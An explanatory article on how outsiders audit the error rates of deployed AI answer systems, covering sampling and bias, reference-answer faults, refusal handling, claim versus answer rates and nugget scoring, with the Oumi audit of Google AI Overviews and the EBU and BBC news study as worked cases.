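# Auditing the error rates of deployed AI answer systems

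## What an audited error rate says

An error rate is how often an answer system gives wrong answers, as in "This assistant is wrong 9% of the time." An answer system is a product that replies to users' questions in its own words, such as the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude, or the AI summary that a search engine places above its links. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Few of them can work out the error rate themselves, and outsiders have begun to measure it for them.

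A real audit also found an error rate of 9%. In February 2026 the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches on behalf of the *New York Times* and found that Google's AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time. Google disputed the result, and nearly all of the dispute was about what the number described. Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* reports that Google objected to the questions, to the answers Oumi treated as correct, and to Oumi's use of one AI model to grade another.

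### What the sentence leaves out

Nobody could check the 9% figure as it stands, because the sentence leaves out which questions people asked, what the 9% is a share of, what counts as wrong, and which version of the assistant answered and when.

Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI's trainers wrote. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer and had to have drawn a false answer from one of two older OpenAI models. The second requirement should make the set harder than ordinary searches, but a question with one short answer may be easier to get right than a request for advice. The 9% error rate on SimpleQA could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for what people really type into Google.

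The unit an audit counts matters just as much. Suppose that every answer makes ten claims, each a single checkable statement, that one wrong claim makes the whole answer wrong, and that errors fall independently. If 9% of an assistant's answers are wrong, only about 0.9% of its claims are wrong, but 38% of its five-answer conversations contain a wrong answer. Real errors cluster, which would narrow these gaps. Audits of AI medical scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, show a similar spread. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes that three such products wrote. An earlier study it cites, by researchers with ties to a vendor, found invented content in 1.47% of sentences. The notes came from different systems, so the unit does not explain the whole difference, but it must explain a good deal of it.

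Fox and colleagues put a fifth of their notes through reviews that differed in strictness. The share with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on what counted as wrong.

An audited error rate can quickly go out of date. Oumi had run the same test in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the hardest questions, and found 15% of the answers wrong. The rate fell to 9% after Google switched to Gemini 3, and by May 2026 Google had launched a newer model. Outsiders often cannot identify the version they tested. Fox and colleagues got no version identifier from any of the three scribes and could only date their notes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks".

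*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft researchers, proposes a template that makes these choices explicit. It describes every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Here the concept is wrongness, and an instance is one answer, one claim or one conversation. The population is the full set of question-and-answer events that the rate is meant to describe, so it determines which questions, system version and period the rate covers.

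The amount is the quantity the auditor wants to know, which statisticians call the estimand. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) also use this term in *ASSERT*, and they built an auditing tool around the template. For an error rate, the estimand is a share, but an auditor could choose an average instead. The scribe audit verified 618 findings in 565 notes, an average of more than one per note, although over two-thirds of the notes had none.

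A complete statement of an audited error rate might read: "Of the answers that this assistant gave to questions typed in English by users in Britain during March 2026, 9% contained at least one false claim." This is specific enough for someone else to check.

### From a sample to a rate

No auditor can grade every answer from a product that receives billions of prompts a day. The auditor grades a sample and uses it to estimate the error rate of all the answers, with methods from survey statistics that long predate chatbots.

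The target population is the set of events that the rate should describe. The sampling frame is the list or source from which the auditor draws. For the British example, the ideal frame would be the company's complete log of English-language questions from Britain in March. Real frames usually miss some events, list others twice, or include some that do not belong.

The auditor draws a probability sample from the frame, meaning that every item in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Statistics Canada's survey guidance gives the same condition. The simplest kind is a simple random sample, in which every possible set of the chosen size is equally likely to be selected. Because the chances of selection are known, the auditor can calculate how far the sample's error rate is likely to be from the frame's.

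An audited error rate can differ from the true rate because of chance error or bias. Chance error depends on which answers happen to be sampled, so it varies from sample to sample. Bias is systematic and shifts the estimate in the same direction for every sample drawn by the same method.

The standard error measures the typical size of the chance error. To calculate it, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the true error rate is *p*, these scores have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root returns the result to the units of the rate:

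standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The true *p* is unknown, so the auditor uses the sample's error rate instead. Suppose 90 answers in a random sample of 1,000 are wrong. The standard error is then the square root of (0.09 × 0.91) / 1,000, which is about 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 1.8 points, each way, so it runs from 7.2% to 10.8%.

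The 95% describes the method. If the auditor drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate. The margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it to plus or minus 0.9 points takes four times as many answers, or 4,000.

Whether this interval is right depends on which questions the accuracy figure is meant to cover. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the US standards agency's February 2026 guidance on evaluating AI, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The formula suits the wider universe. It gives too wide an interval for the fixed set, where no questions are sampled and the only random variation is in the system's answers from one run to the next. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they mean. Even the wider universe contains only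 questions like those in the test, and users may be asking different ones.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

A larger sample reduces chance error but does not reduce bias. During the pandemic, the US health authorities' count of vaccinations gave researchers a figure close to the truth against which to check surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) showed in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a near-complete list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the Facebook survey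 was at one stage no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

They explain this with an identity in which the error of a sample average is the product of three factors:

error = *ρ* × √( (*N* − *n*) / *n* ) × *σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the size of the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of whatever is being measured. *ρ* is the correlation between an item's value and whether the item is in the sample. Random selection keeps *ρ* very close to zero. Other kinds of selection may not, and in a large population even a tiny correlation makes the estimate much less accurate.

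Suppose an answer system gives a billion answers in a month, 9% of them wrong, and an auditor obtains a million that users chose to share. People like to share blunders, so suppose also that *ρ* is 0.005. The square root is then 31.6 and *σ* is 0.286, so the sample's error rate is 13.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. The textbook margin of error for a million answers is plus or minus 0.07 points, so the auditor's figure would look very precise even though it was one and a half times the true rate.

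Enlarging such a sample can make its confidence interval more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. If the sampled fraction and the correlation stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of *n*, according to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, separates sampling risk, which falls as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk. An auditor who examines every transaction can still miss a misstatement by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise the error. In an audit of AI answers, using a lenient grader or testing the wrong product creates the same kind of risk. Wang and colleagues sent identical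 prompts to chat products and to the matching APIs, which give software direct access to a model, and accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the APIs. If an auditor tests the API but reports the result for the chat product, a larger sample will not remove that gap.

The same reasoning applies to the dispute over AI Overviews. If Oumi's 4,326 questions had been a random sample of searches, the margin of error would have been under one percentage point. But Google's complaints all alleged bias, and adding more SimpleQA questions would not have addressed them.

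### Who does the measuring

Companies constantly test their own products, with far better access than any outsider. An external audit differs in who carries it out and who controls the result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual classification. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own product, a contractual partner such as a customer conducts or commissions a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. The paper calls oversight external only when the overseer has no direct employment or contractual tie to the company, so a consultant the company pays may count as a third party without being external. It cites HireVue, a seller of hiring software, which controlled the publication of an audit by a firm it had hired. Conflicting accounts of the findings followed.

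Under the PCAOB's financial auditing standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. But the standard also expects auditors to use the company's records, after testing whether they are accurate and complete. Outside auditors of answer systems can seldom do this. Brundage and colleagues note that third parties may lack the access that companies have, though they may also be free of the companies' conflict of interest. In the other industries that Raji and colleagues surveyed, every audit system had some way to access confidential information.

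The main missing record is the log of what users asked. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that AI companies own and guard this log, so the study had to rely on a public substitute called WildChat. The Allen Institute for AI collected the WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free chatbots on a website for machine-learning developers. The study calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but heavy users dominate it, and the study says it does not represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

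So outsiders mostly write or borrow their questions and type them into the product as a user would. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this is a good method and "unfortunately, the only option we have". This method leaves every outside audit open to Google's objection that these are not the questions people ask. Google is well placed to settle the point, but according to David Bader, a data scientist Ortiz also interviewed, it has published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own.

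### Estimating, testing and hunting

An audit can estimate a system's error rate, but a buyer or regulator may care only whether the rate is below a limit. They set this limit, called the tolerable error rate, before the audit starts. A test against the limit can be inconclusive even when the estimate is below it. For example, 90 wrong answers in 1,000 do not show that a system meets a 10% limit, because the confidence interval around the 9% estimate extends to 10.8%.

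Other auditors pick the questions most likely to make the system fail, such as those behind earlier complaints, to find out what can go wrong. For rare and serious faults this works far better than random sampling, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. But this method can't produce an error rate for the system. If an auditor tries 200 suspicious questions and gets 80 wrong answers, the 40% depends as much on how the auditor chose the questions as on the product. *AS 1105* applies the same rule to accounts. Auditors may select items because they look suspicious or have a history of error, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population".

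An error rate from test cases designed to expose faults is not a reliable upper limit on the rate in typical use. Chouldechova and colleagues expect a sample of adversarial prompts to vastly overestimate how common a fault is in typical use, and that must usually be right. But in the scribe audit, Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios around details that scribes tend to mishandle, and 18.3% of the resulting notes contained a verified failure. The figure was 43.4% for recorded consultations between British clinicians and actors playing patients, which were not designed to provoke errors.

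## What counts as a wrong answer

To compute an error rate, an auditor needs a rule for calling an answer wrong. Audits of answer systems mostly use one of four. An answer is wrong if:

- it fails to match a reference answer, which is the answer that the audit treats as correct;
- it contains any false claim;
- the sources it cites do not support its claims; or
- it would mislead a reader.

In 2025 the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot what NATO does. According to Copilot's answer, NATO had 30 members and Sweden had not yet joined. But Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. The answer accurately cited a CBC story, but one from 2023. The case comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) to how assistants get news wrong.

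An auditor whose reference answer is "NATO is an alliance for mutual defence" would probably pass Copilot's answer, since the question was not about membership. An auditor who fails any answer containing a false claim would fail it. One who checks the claims against the cited source would pass it, because the 2023 story supports them. The answer misleads a reader who wants to know whether NATO would defend Sweden, but does little harm to one who only wants the general idea.

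A true claim can also fail if the cited sources don't support it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) marked as unsupported a claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the AXS website, because none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. The claim could still be true. An answer can mislead by leaving something out, even if it matches the reference, follows its sources and contains nothing false.

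The rule for what counts as wrong can greatly change the error rate for the same answers. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They counted a problem as significant if it "could materially mislead the user". They found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of the answers, with sourcing in 31%, and with missing context in 14%. Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem if small ones are included.

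The measured error rate also depends on how specific the check is. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and used an AI model to grade the AI Overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. Where the criteria included a general check for factually incorrect information, 93.4% of the overviews passed it. For 2,065 overviews, the physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. Among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% made such a claim. Graders apparently miss many faults they haven't been told to look for. But 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, which a search for false claims would not find.

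Agnoli and colleagues also found essentially no correlation (0.01) between how well an overview met the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness and how many of its statements the cited pages supported. Support is useful for judging whether a user can check an answer, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether the answer is true.

### The Oumi audit of AI Overviews

Oumi's audit for the *New York Times* checked whether each answer matched a reference answer and whether sources supported it. The questions came from SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A human annotator wrote each question, with an answer and a link to a page that supported it. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A typical question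 is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

Oumi's software entered the questions into Google through an automated browser, expanded each AI Overview, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. If no overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. It also collected the text behind the citations. Most of Google's citation links lead to a specific passage on a web page, and Oumi analysed only the answers where every link did this and it could find the passages.

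Two AI models graded the overviews. One compared each overview with SimpleQA's reference answer. Oumi calls this model GPT-5 when describing the experiment but GPT-4 when describing its hand checks, so it is unclear which one produced the headline figure. The other, Oumi's unreleased model HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

In the headline figures of 85% correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, an overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it gave the right year and then added a false detail. Oumi also reported a stricter measure, which required the answer to be correct and the cited passages to support every claim in it. In February, 39% of answers met it.

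AI Overviews got worse by the stricter measure, which counts an answer as wrong unless it is both correct and fully supported. The *Times* article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. About 54% of all answers were therefore correct and fully supported in October (0.85 × 0.63), compared with about 40% in February (0.91 × 0.44). The error rate by this measure rose from about 46% to about 60%, while the error rate counting only incorrect answers fell from 15% to 9%.

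Both February figures call for some caution. Neither Oumi nor the *Times* gives the number of answers that remained after Oumi dropped those with missing passages. The 4,326 in the headlines is the number of searches, so the margin of error may be wider than it would be for 4,326 answers. The dropped answers could also have been better or worse than the rest. Agnoli and colleagues offer some reassurance on this last point. They found that overviews with no citations met the physicians' criteria about as well as the others, though only on health questions.

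The 39% figure is the less reliable one because it depends on what counts as the source. Oumi checked claims against only the cited passages and found 33% unsupported. It acknowledged that Google's model may have drawn on the rest of the page or on pages it did not cite. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims against the full text of the cited pages and found 11% unsupported. The two audits also used different questions and graders, so the difference in source text can't explain the whole gap.

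The two audits are much closer when whole answers are compared. Xu and colleagues found every claim supported in only 41.9% of overviews, compared with 44% of Oumi's correct answers. This is probably because Xu and colleagues split each overview into about 13 small claims, while Oumi graded sentences. Xu and colleagues found 11% of claims unsupported. If those errors were independent, only 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported, so the unsupported claims must cluster heavily in some answers.

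A claim counted as "unsupported" may still be true. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, a cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims, the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%, and no page the audit covered mentioned the remaining unsupported claims, which made up 7.0%. Some of these may have had support on social media pages, which the audit did not cover.

Google spokesman Ned Adriance told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". Google objected to the choice of questions, which a later section covers, and to errors in SimpleQA's reference answers. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset made by its own researchers. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets, and left readers to decide whether it should have used Google's dataset to test Google's product. Critics also asked how one AI could grade another. Oumi answered that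 Google does the same and that people had checked a small sample of the grades by hand.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Oumi sells tools for building models like HallOumi, and its post about the audit advertises them.

### Errors in the reference answers

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI gave 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions to a third annotator and examined every disagreement by hand. They found that 2.8% of the 1,000 questions were faulty or had faulty reference answers. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed or there were two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

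A faulty reference can change the verdict on at most one answer. If 3% of the references are faulty, the true error rate is therefore within 3 points of the measured one, so Oumi's 9% could mean anything from 6% to 12%. The lower half of that range is more likely, because a correct answer to a question with a faulty reference will usually be marked wrong. Three points hardly mattered in 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o got 61% of SimpleQA wrong without web search, but for a system that gets 9% wrong, faulty references could account for a third of the apparent errors.

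The real share of faulty references may be above 3%, since a third annotator who relied on the same mistaken web page would have agreed with the reference. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked the references against several sources. Their final set has only 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions, but most of the cuts had nothing to do with errors. They cut the set to 1,218 by removing near-duplicates (119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and questions on overrepresented topics.

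Haas and colleagues dropped 101 of these 1,218 questions because they were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and 44 more because their sources did not agree on a number to within 5%. That removed 12% of the questions, and they also corrected some of the other answers. The 12% probably overstates the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA as a whole, because the researchers had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong at earlier stages. Models are especially likely to be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is faulty.

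The new grading instructions also accept a range of values for many numerical answers. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. A reply of 8,333 was wrong under OpenAI's grading instructions but is right under the new ones, which accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

These corrections undercut Oumi's reply to Google. They raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, to keep the test hard, and the score fell to 55.6, close to the 55.1 it had on the original SimpleQA. Similar scores on the two sets therefore don't show that the faulty references were harmless, because removing those questions offset much of the gain from the corrections.

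Haas and colleagues also report nearly perfect scores on the corrected set when models can search the web, as AI Overviews do. So Google's complaint about the references is plausible, and the references may explain a good part of the 9%. But those scores did not come from AI Overviews, and the *Times* found overviews that were plainly wrong, including one that dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987, although a newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986.

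An auditor who suspects that the references contain errors should re-check them for the answers marked wrong and for a sample of those marked right. Re-checking only the apparent errors can lower the measured error rate but not raise it.

### Changing facts and false premises

SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time. So does one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, unless the question itself fixes the date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" This keeps the reference answers valid, but it leaves out a kind of question that is hard for answer systems. In May 2025, after Pope Francis had died, ChatGPT named him as the current Pope, although the page it cited had the correct information. In the EBU and BBC study, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing,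 compared with 9% of the answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. An audit restricted to stable facts will probably understate the error rate for news.

An audit that asks about changing facts needs reference answers that were true when the system replied. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checks for outdated references by picking out a benchmark's time-sensitive questions, retrieving current answers from the web, and comparing them with the stored references and the models' replies. Cited pages change too. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in their climate category, largely because weather sites had updated their forecasts before the researchers' software captured the pages. Many of the temperatures marked as unsupported had probably been right when Google displayed them. Saving the cited pages along with the answer avoids this problem.

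Questions with a false premise raise a different problem, because any direct answer to them is wrong. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. According to the Miami Herald, Google listed him first and mentioned his victory. The answer was false, even though its source supported it. Adriance said that most such examples are searches people wouldn't actually do.

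Matching against a reference answer works badly when the question contains a false assumption. *SimpleQA Verified* instructs its automated grader to ignore any correction to the question, as long as the direct answer is right. That is sensible when the question contains a small slip, such as a wrong end date for a governor's term, but it gives no credit to a system that spots a serious false assumption. An auditor who includes such questions has to write a reference answer that rejects the assumption, and mark any answer that accepts it as wrong.

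### Refusals and the denominator

Wei and colleagues grade every response to SimpleQA as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and they count "I don't know" as not attempted. It can be hard to tell an incorrect response from one that doesn't attempt an answer. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him, but reported no record of his induction. A lenient grader might mark that as not attempted, but most users would take it to mean that he was never inducted.

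After identifying the refusals, the auditor can count them as errors, count them as correct, or exclude them. If *W* is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer and *R* is the share that get a refusal, the three error rates are *W* + *R*, *W*, and *W* / (1 − *R*), respectively.

Haas and colleagues tested two models from 2025 without web search, and the models refused at very different rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of the questions right and 16.3% wrong, and refused the other 64.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 50.9% right and 43.7% wrong, and refused 5.4%.

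| Treatment of refusals | Claude Opus 4 error rate | GPT-5 error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 80.8% | 49.1% |
| Count as correct | 16.3% | 43.7% |
| Leave out | 45.9% | 46.2% |

GPT-5 has a far lower error rate than Claude Opus 4 if refusals count as errors, a far higher one if they count as correct, and nearly the same one if they are left out. The top row shows how often a system will fail to help, the middle row how often it will give a false answer, and the bottom row how far to trust the answers it does give. Readers can work out all three rates if the auditor publishes the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

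Counting refusals as correct gives a system that refuses everything an error rate of zero, while counting them as errors rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems by giving one point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal, and minus *p* points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p* / (1 + *p*), which is 90% when *p* is 9. The auditor still has to choose *p*, and the choice can change how systems rank. On the figures above, Claude Opus 4 overtakes GPT-5 once *p* is above about 1.2.

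For some products, how refusals are counted makes little difference to the error rate. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so leaving them out could shift the error rate by about half a percentage point at most.

The closest AI Overviews come to a refusal is when a search produces no overview, which happens often. Xu and colleagues got an overview for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, though for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Oumi's 9% is a share of the overviews it could analyse, not of all searches, but the *Times* article combined it with Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but only if every search produces an overview. If 13.7% do, the figure is about 7 million, roughly a seventh as many.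 That figure is rough too, because trending searches are not typical (half of the ones in this sample were about sport).

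## Partly correct answers

In May 2025 the Dutch public broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope, but correctly added that he had died on 21 April 2025. The EBU and BBC collected this answer in their audit of AI assistants. An auditor could score it in at least five ways.

The simplest scoring method is to pass or fail the whole answer, and Copilot's would fail. A graded scale might distinguish between no fault, a minor fault and a serious one, and naming a dead Pope is surely serious. If the auditor counted claims separately, the answer would score half. If the auditor first listed the facts that a good answer must contain, it would score zero, because it never mentions Leo XIV. The auditor could also weight each fault by its severity and add up the weights.

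A pass-fail rate is the easiest measure to understand because it is a share of answers. But an answer with one wrong date counts the same as an answer that is wrong throughout or, if the auditor forgives small errors, the same as a perfect one.

Some audits avoid partly correct answers by asking multiple-choice questions. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 such questions about the day's BBC News stories. The best three chose the right option 94% to 96% of the time. When the chatbots had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. People don't usually give a chatbot a list of options, so the lower figures are probably closer to its accuracy in ordinary use.

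The same researchers slipped a false detail into some questions and scored separately whether the chatbot detected the falsehood and whether its final answer was right. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 detected 59% and answered 70% correctly. A pass-fail score for the final answer would have shown only that Grok did better.

### From claims to answers

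Counting claims keeps more of the detail, but the rate per claim can look very different from the rate per answer. Suppose every answer makes *k* claims, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. An answer is free of errors only if all *k* claims are right, so:

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of such answers contain an error. A company that says 98% of its product's claims are right and a critic who says a third of its answers contain a mistake can therefore both be correct.

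Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of answers affected. Take 1,000 of these answers. They make 20,000 claims, of which 400 are wrong. If no answer has more than one wrong claim, 400 answers (40%) contain an error. Independent errors would fall in about 332 answers. If the wrong claims come in fours, only 100 answers (10%) contain any, and if every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 20 (2%) do. A claim rate of 2% is therefore compatible with any answer rate from 2% to 40%. To get from one to the other, the auditor needs to know how many wrong claims a faulty answer contains on average, where a faulty answer is one with at least one wrong claim:

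share of answers with an error = wrong claims per answer ÷ wrong claims per faulty answer

Errors cluster partly because models build on their own mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) examined the false claims that GPT-4 made when explaining wrong answers, and found that GPT-4 could recognise 87% of them as false when they were presented separately. Bad sources are probably another reason. The Stanford researchers attributed about a third of their chatbots' wrong answers to pages on related subjects that gave different facts. An assistant that writes several sentences from such a page could easily get most of them wrong.

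Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, counted the wrong claims in each answer from eight experimental systems that search a body of law and write answers from what they find. They counted a claim as wrong if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. On Luxembourg's civil code, the least accurate system made 6.1 claims per answer, and 17.9% of them were wrong. Errors appeared in 45.8% of its answers (77 of 168), compared with the roughly 60% to 70% expected if errors were independent. The average faulty answer contained two wrong claims.

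That range is wide partly because "the share of claims that are wrong" has two meanings. The 17.9% seems to be the average of the answers' individual error rates. Pooling the claims from all the answers gives a lower figure, about 15%, because the shorter answers tended to have higher error rates. Auditors should say which of the two they are reporting.

Answer length matters as much as clustering. On questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a system built on GPT-5 and another built on GPT-4 each gave 30 faulty answers out of 149. But only 1.5% of the GPT-5 system's claims were wrong, compared with 3.0% of the GPT-4 system's. The GPT-5 system averaged 17.9 claims per answer and the GPT-4 system 6.9, so an answer from the GPT-5 system had far more places where an error could occur. Someone who reads a whole answer is equally likely to encounter an error from either system, but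 gets more than twice as much information from the GPT-5 system.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. Longer answers may also explain this difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model's answers to health questions were 24% longer on average. If the number of claims grew in proportion, false claims per response fell by only about 17% (0.67 × 1.24 ≈ 0.83). That is close to 18%, though the lengths come from a different set of prompts.

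Padding an answer also lowers its claim rate. If one claim in five is wrong, the rate is 20%. Adding 15 statements that everybody knows to be true lowers it to 5% without correcting the wrong claim.

### Facts that an answer leaves out

A grader who checks an answer claim by claim judges only what the answer contains. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but the source also explains that researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, 25 of which climate change had intensified. Because the answer omits this, it suggests that climate change intensified 11% of the events investigated, rather than 86%.

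A careful grader might catch this one, because the word "analysed" is wrong. Copilot's answer to Czech Radio about China's exports would be harder to catch. Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them.

Search researchers have had a method for measuring omissions since 2003. In NIST's TREC evaluations, assessors list the facts that a good answer should contain, called nuggets. They mark each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it or "okay" if it is merely useful, then check which nuggets each answer includes. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an answer can support a nugget fully, partly or not at all. Its main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, so partial support earns no credit.

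The score depends heavily on who decides what is vital. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the Atlantic trade in slaves and goods. Pradeep and colleagues print five nuggets from each of two lists, one written by an AI model and the other edited by human assessors, along with one answer's grades against each. On the first list, the answer fully supports two of the four vital nuggets, which is 50%, and partly supports a third, about exchanging slaves for firearms. On the second list, the only vital nugget is that African rulers sold slaves to European traders. The answer includes it and so scores 100%, despite missing all four "okay" nuggets. These scores cover only the printed nuggets, which are part of each list. An auditor who publishes a nugget score should publish the nuggets too.

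The auditor's treatment of partial support also affects the score. On one set of nuggets, human assessors chose "partial" 6.6% of the time and an AI grader 18.7%. With no credit for partial support, the answers covered 35.6% of the nuggets according to the humans and 27.2% according to the AI. Half credit would raise these figures to about 39% and 37%. Much of the disagreement was about whether support was full or partial, and half credit makes the score less sensitive to that distinction.

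Unlike claim checking, a nugget score does not penalise invented facts, so an answer that includes every vital fact and three inventions gets full marks. An auditor can check for both omissions and inventions by using the two methods together. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that used nuggets to grade completeness and separately checked each sentence against the document it cited. A sentence can pass the second check and still be false if the cited document is wrong.

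The combination also limits what a system can gain by changing the length of its answers. A system that writes very little to avoid errors will miss nuggets, and one that writes a lot to cover more of them has more chances to make a false claim.

The main drawback is the time it takes to make the lists. NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list by hand, and about an hour to edit one that an AI model had drafted. Writing the lists by hand for an audit of 1,000 different questions would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. For 30 questions, it would take 75 hours.

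### The EBU and BBC audit

The EBU and BBC used a graded scale and addressed omissions by asking journalists whether each answer gave a non-expert enough context. The 22 broadcasters, from 18 countries, put 30 core questions to the four assistants in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not consider how difficult the questions were.

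Finland's Yle took part in two languages, so there were 23 sets of questions and a possible 2,760 answers. Refusals, technical failures and absences among the graders reduced this to 2,709. Without seeing the assistants' names, 271 journalists graded these answers and 353 answers to extra questions that some broadcasters had added.

The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a slant that the cited source did not have. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". Staff at each broadcaster then checked the significant issues, but the audit does not describe a similar check of answers that the journalists had passed.

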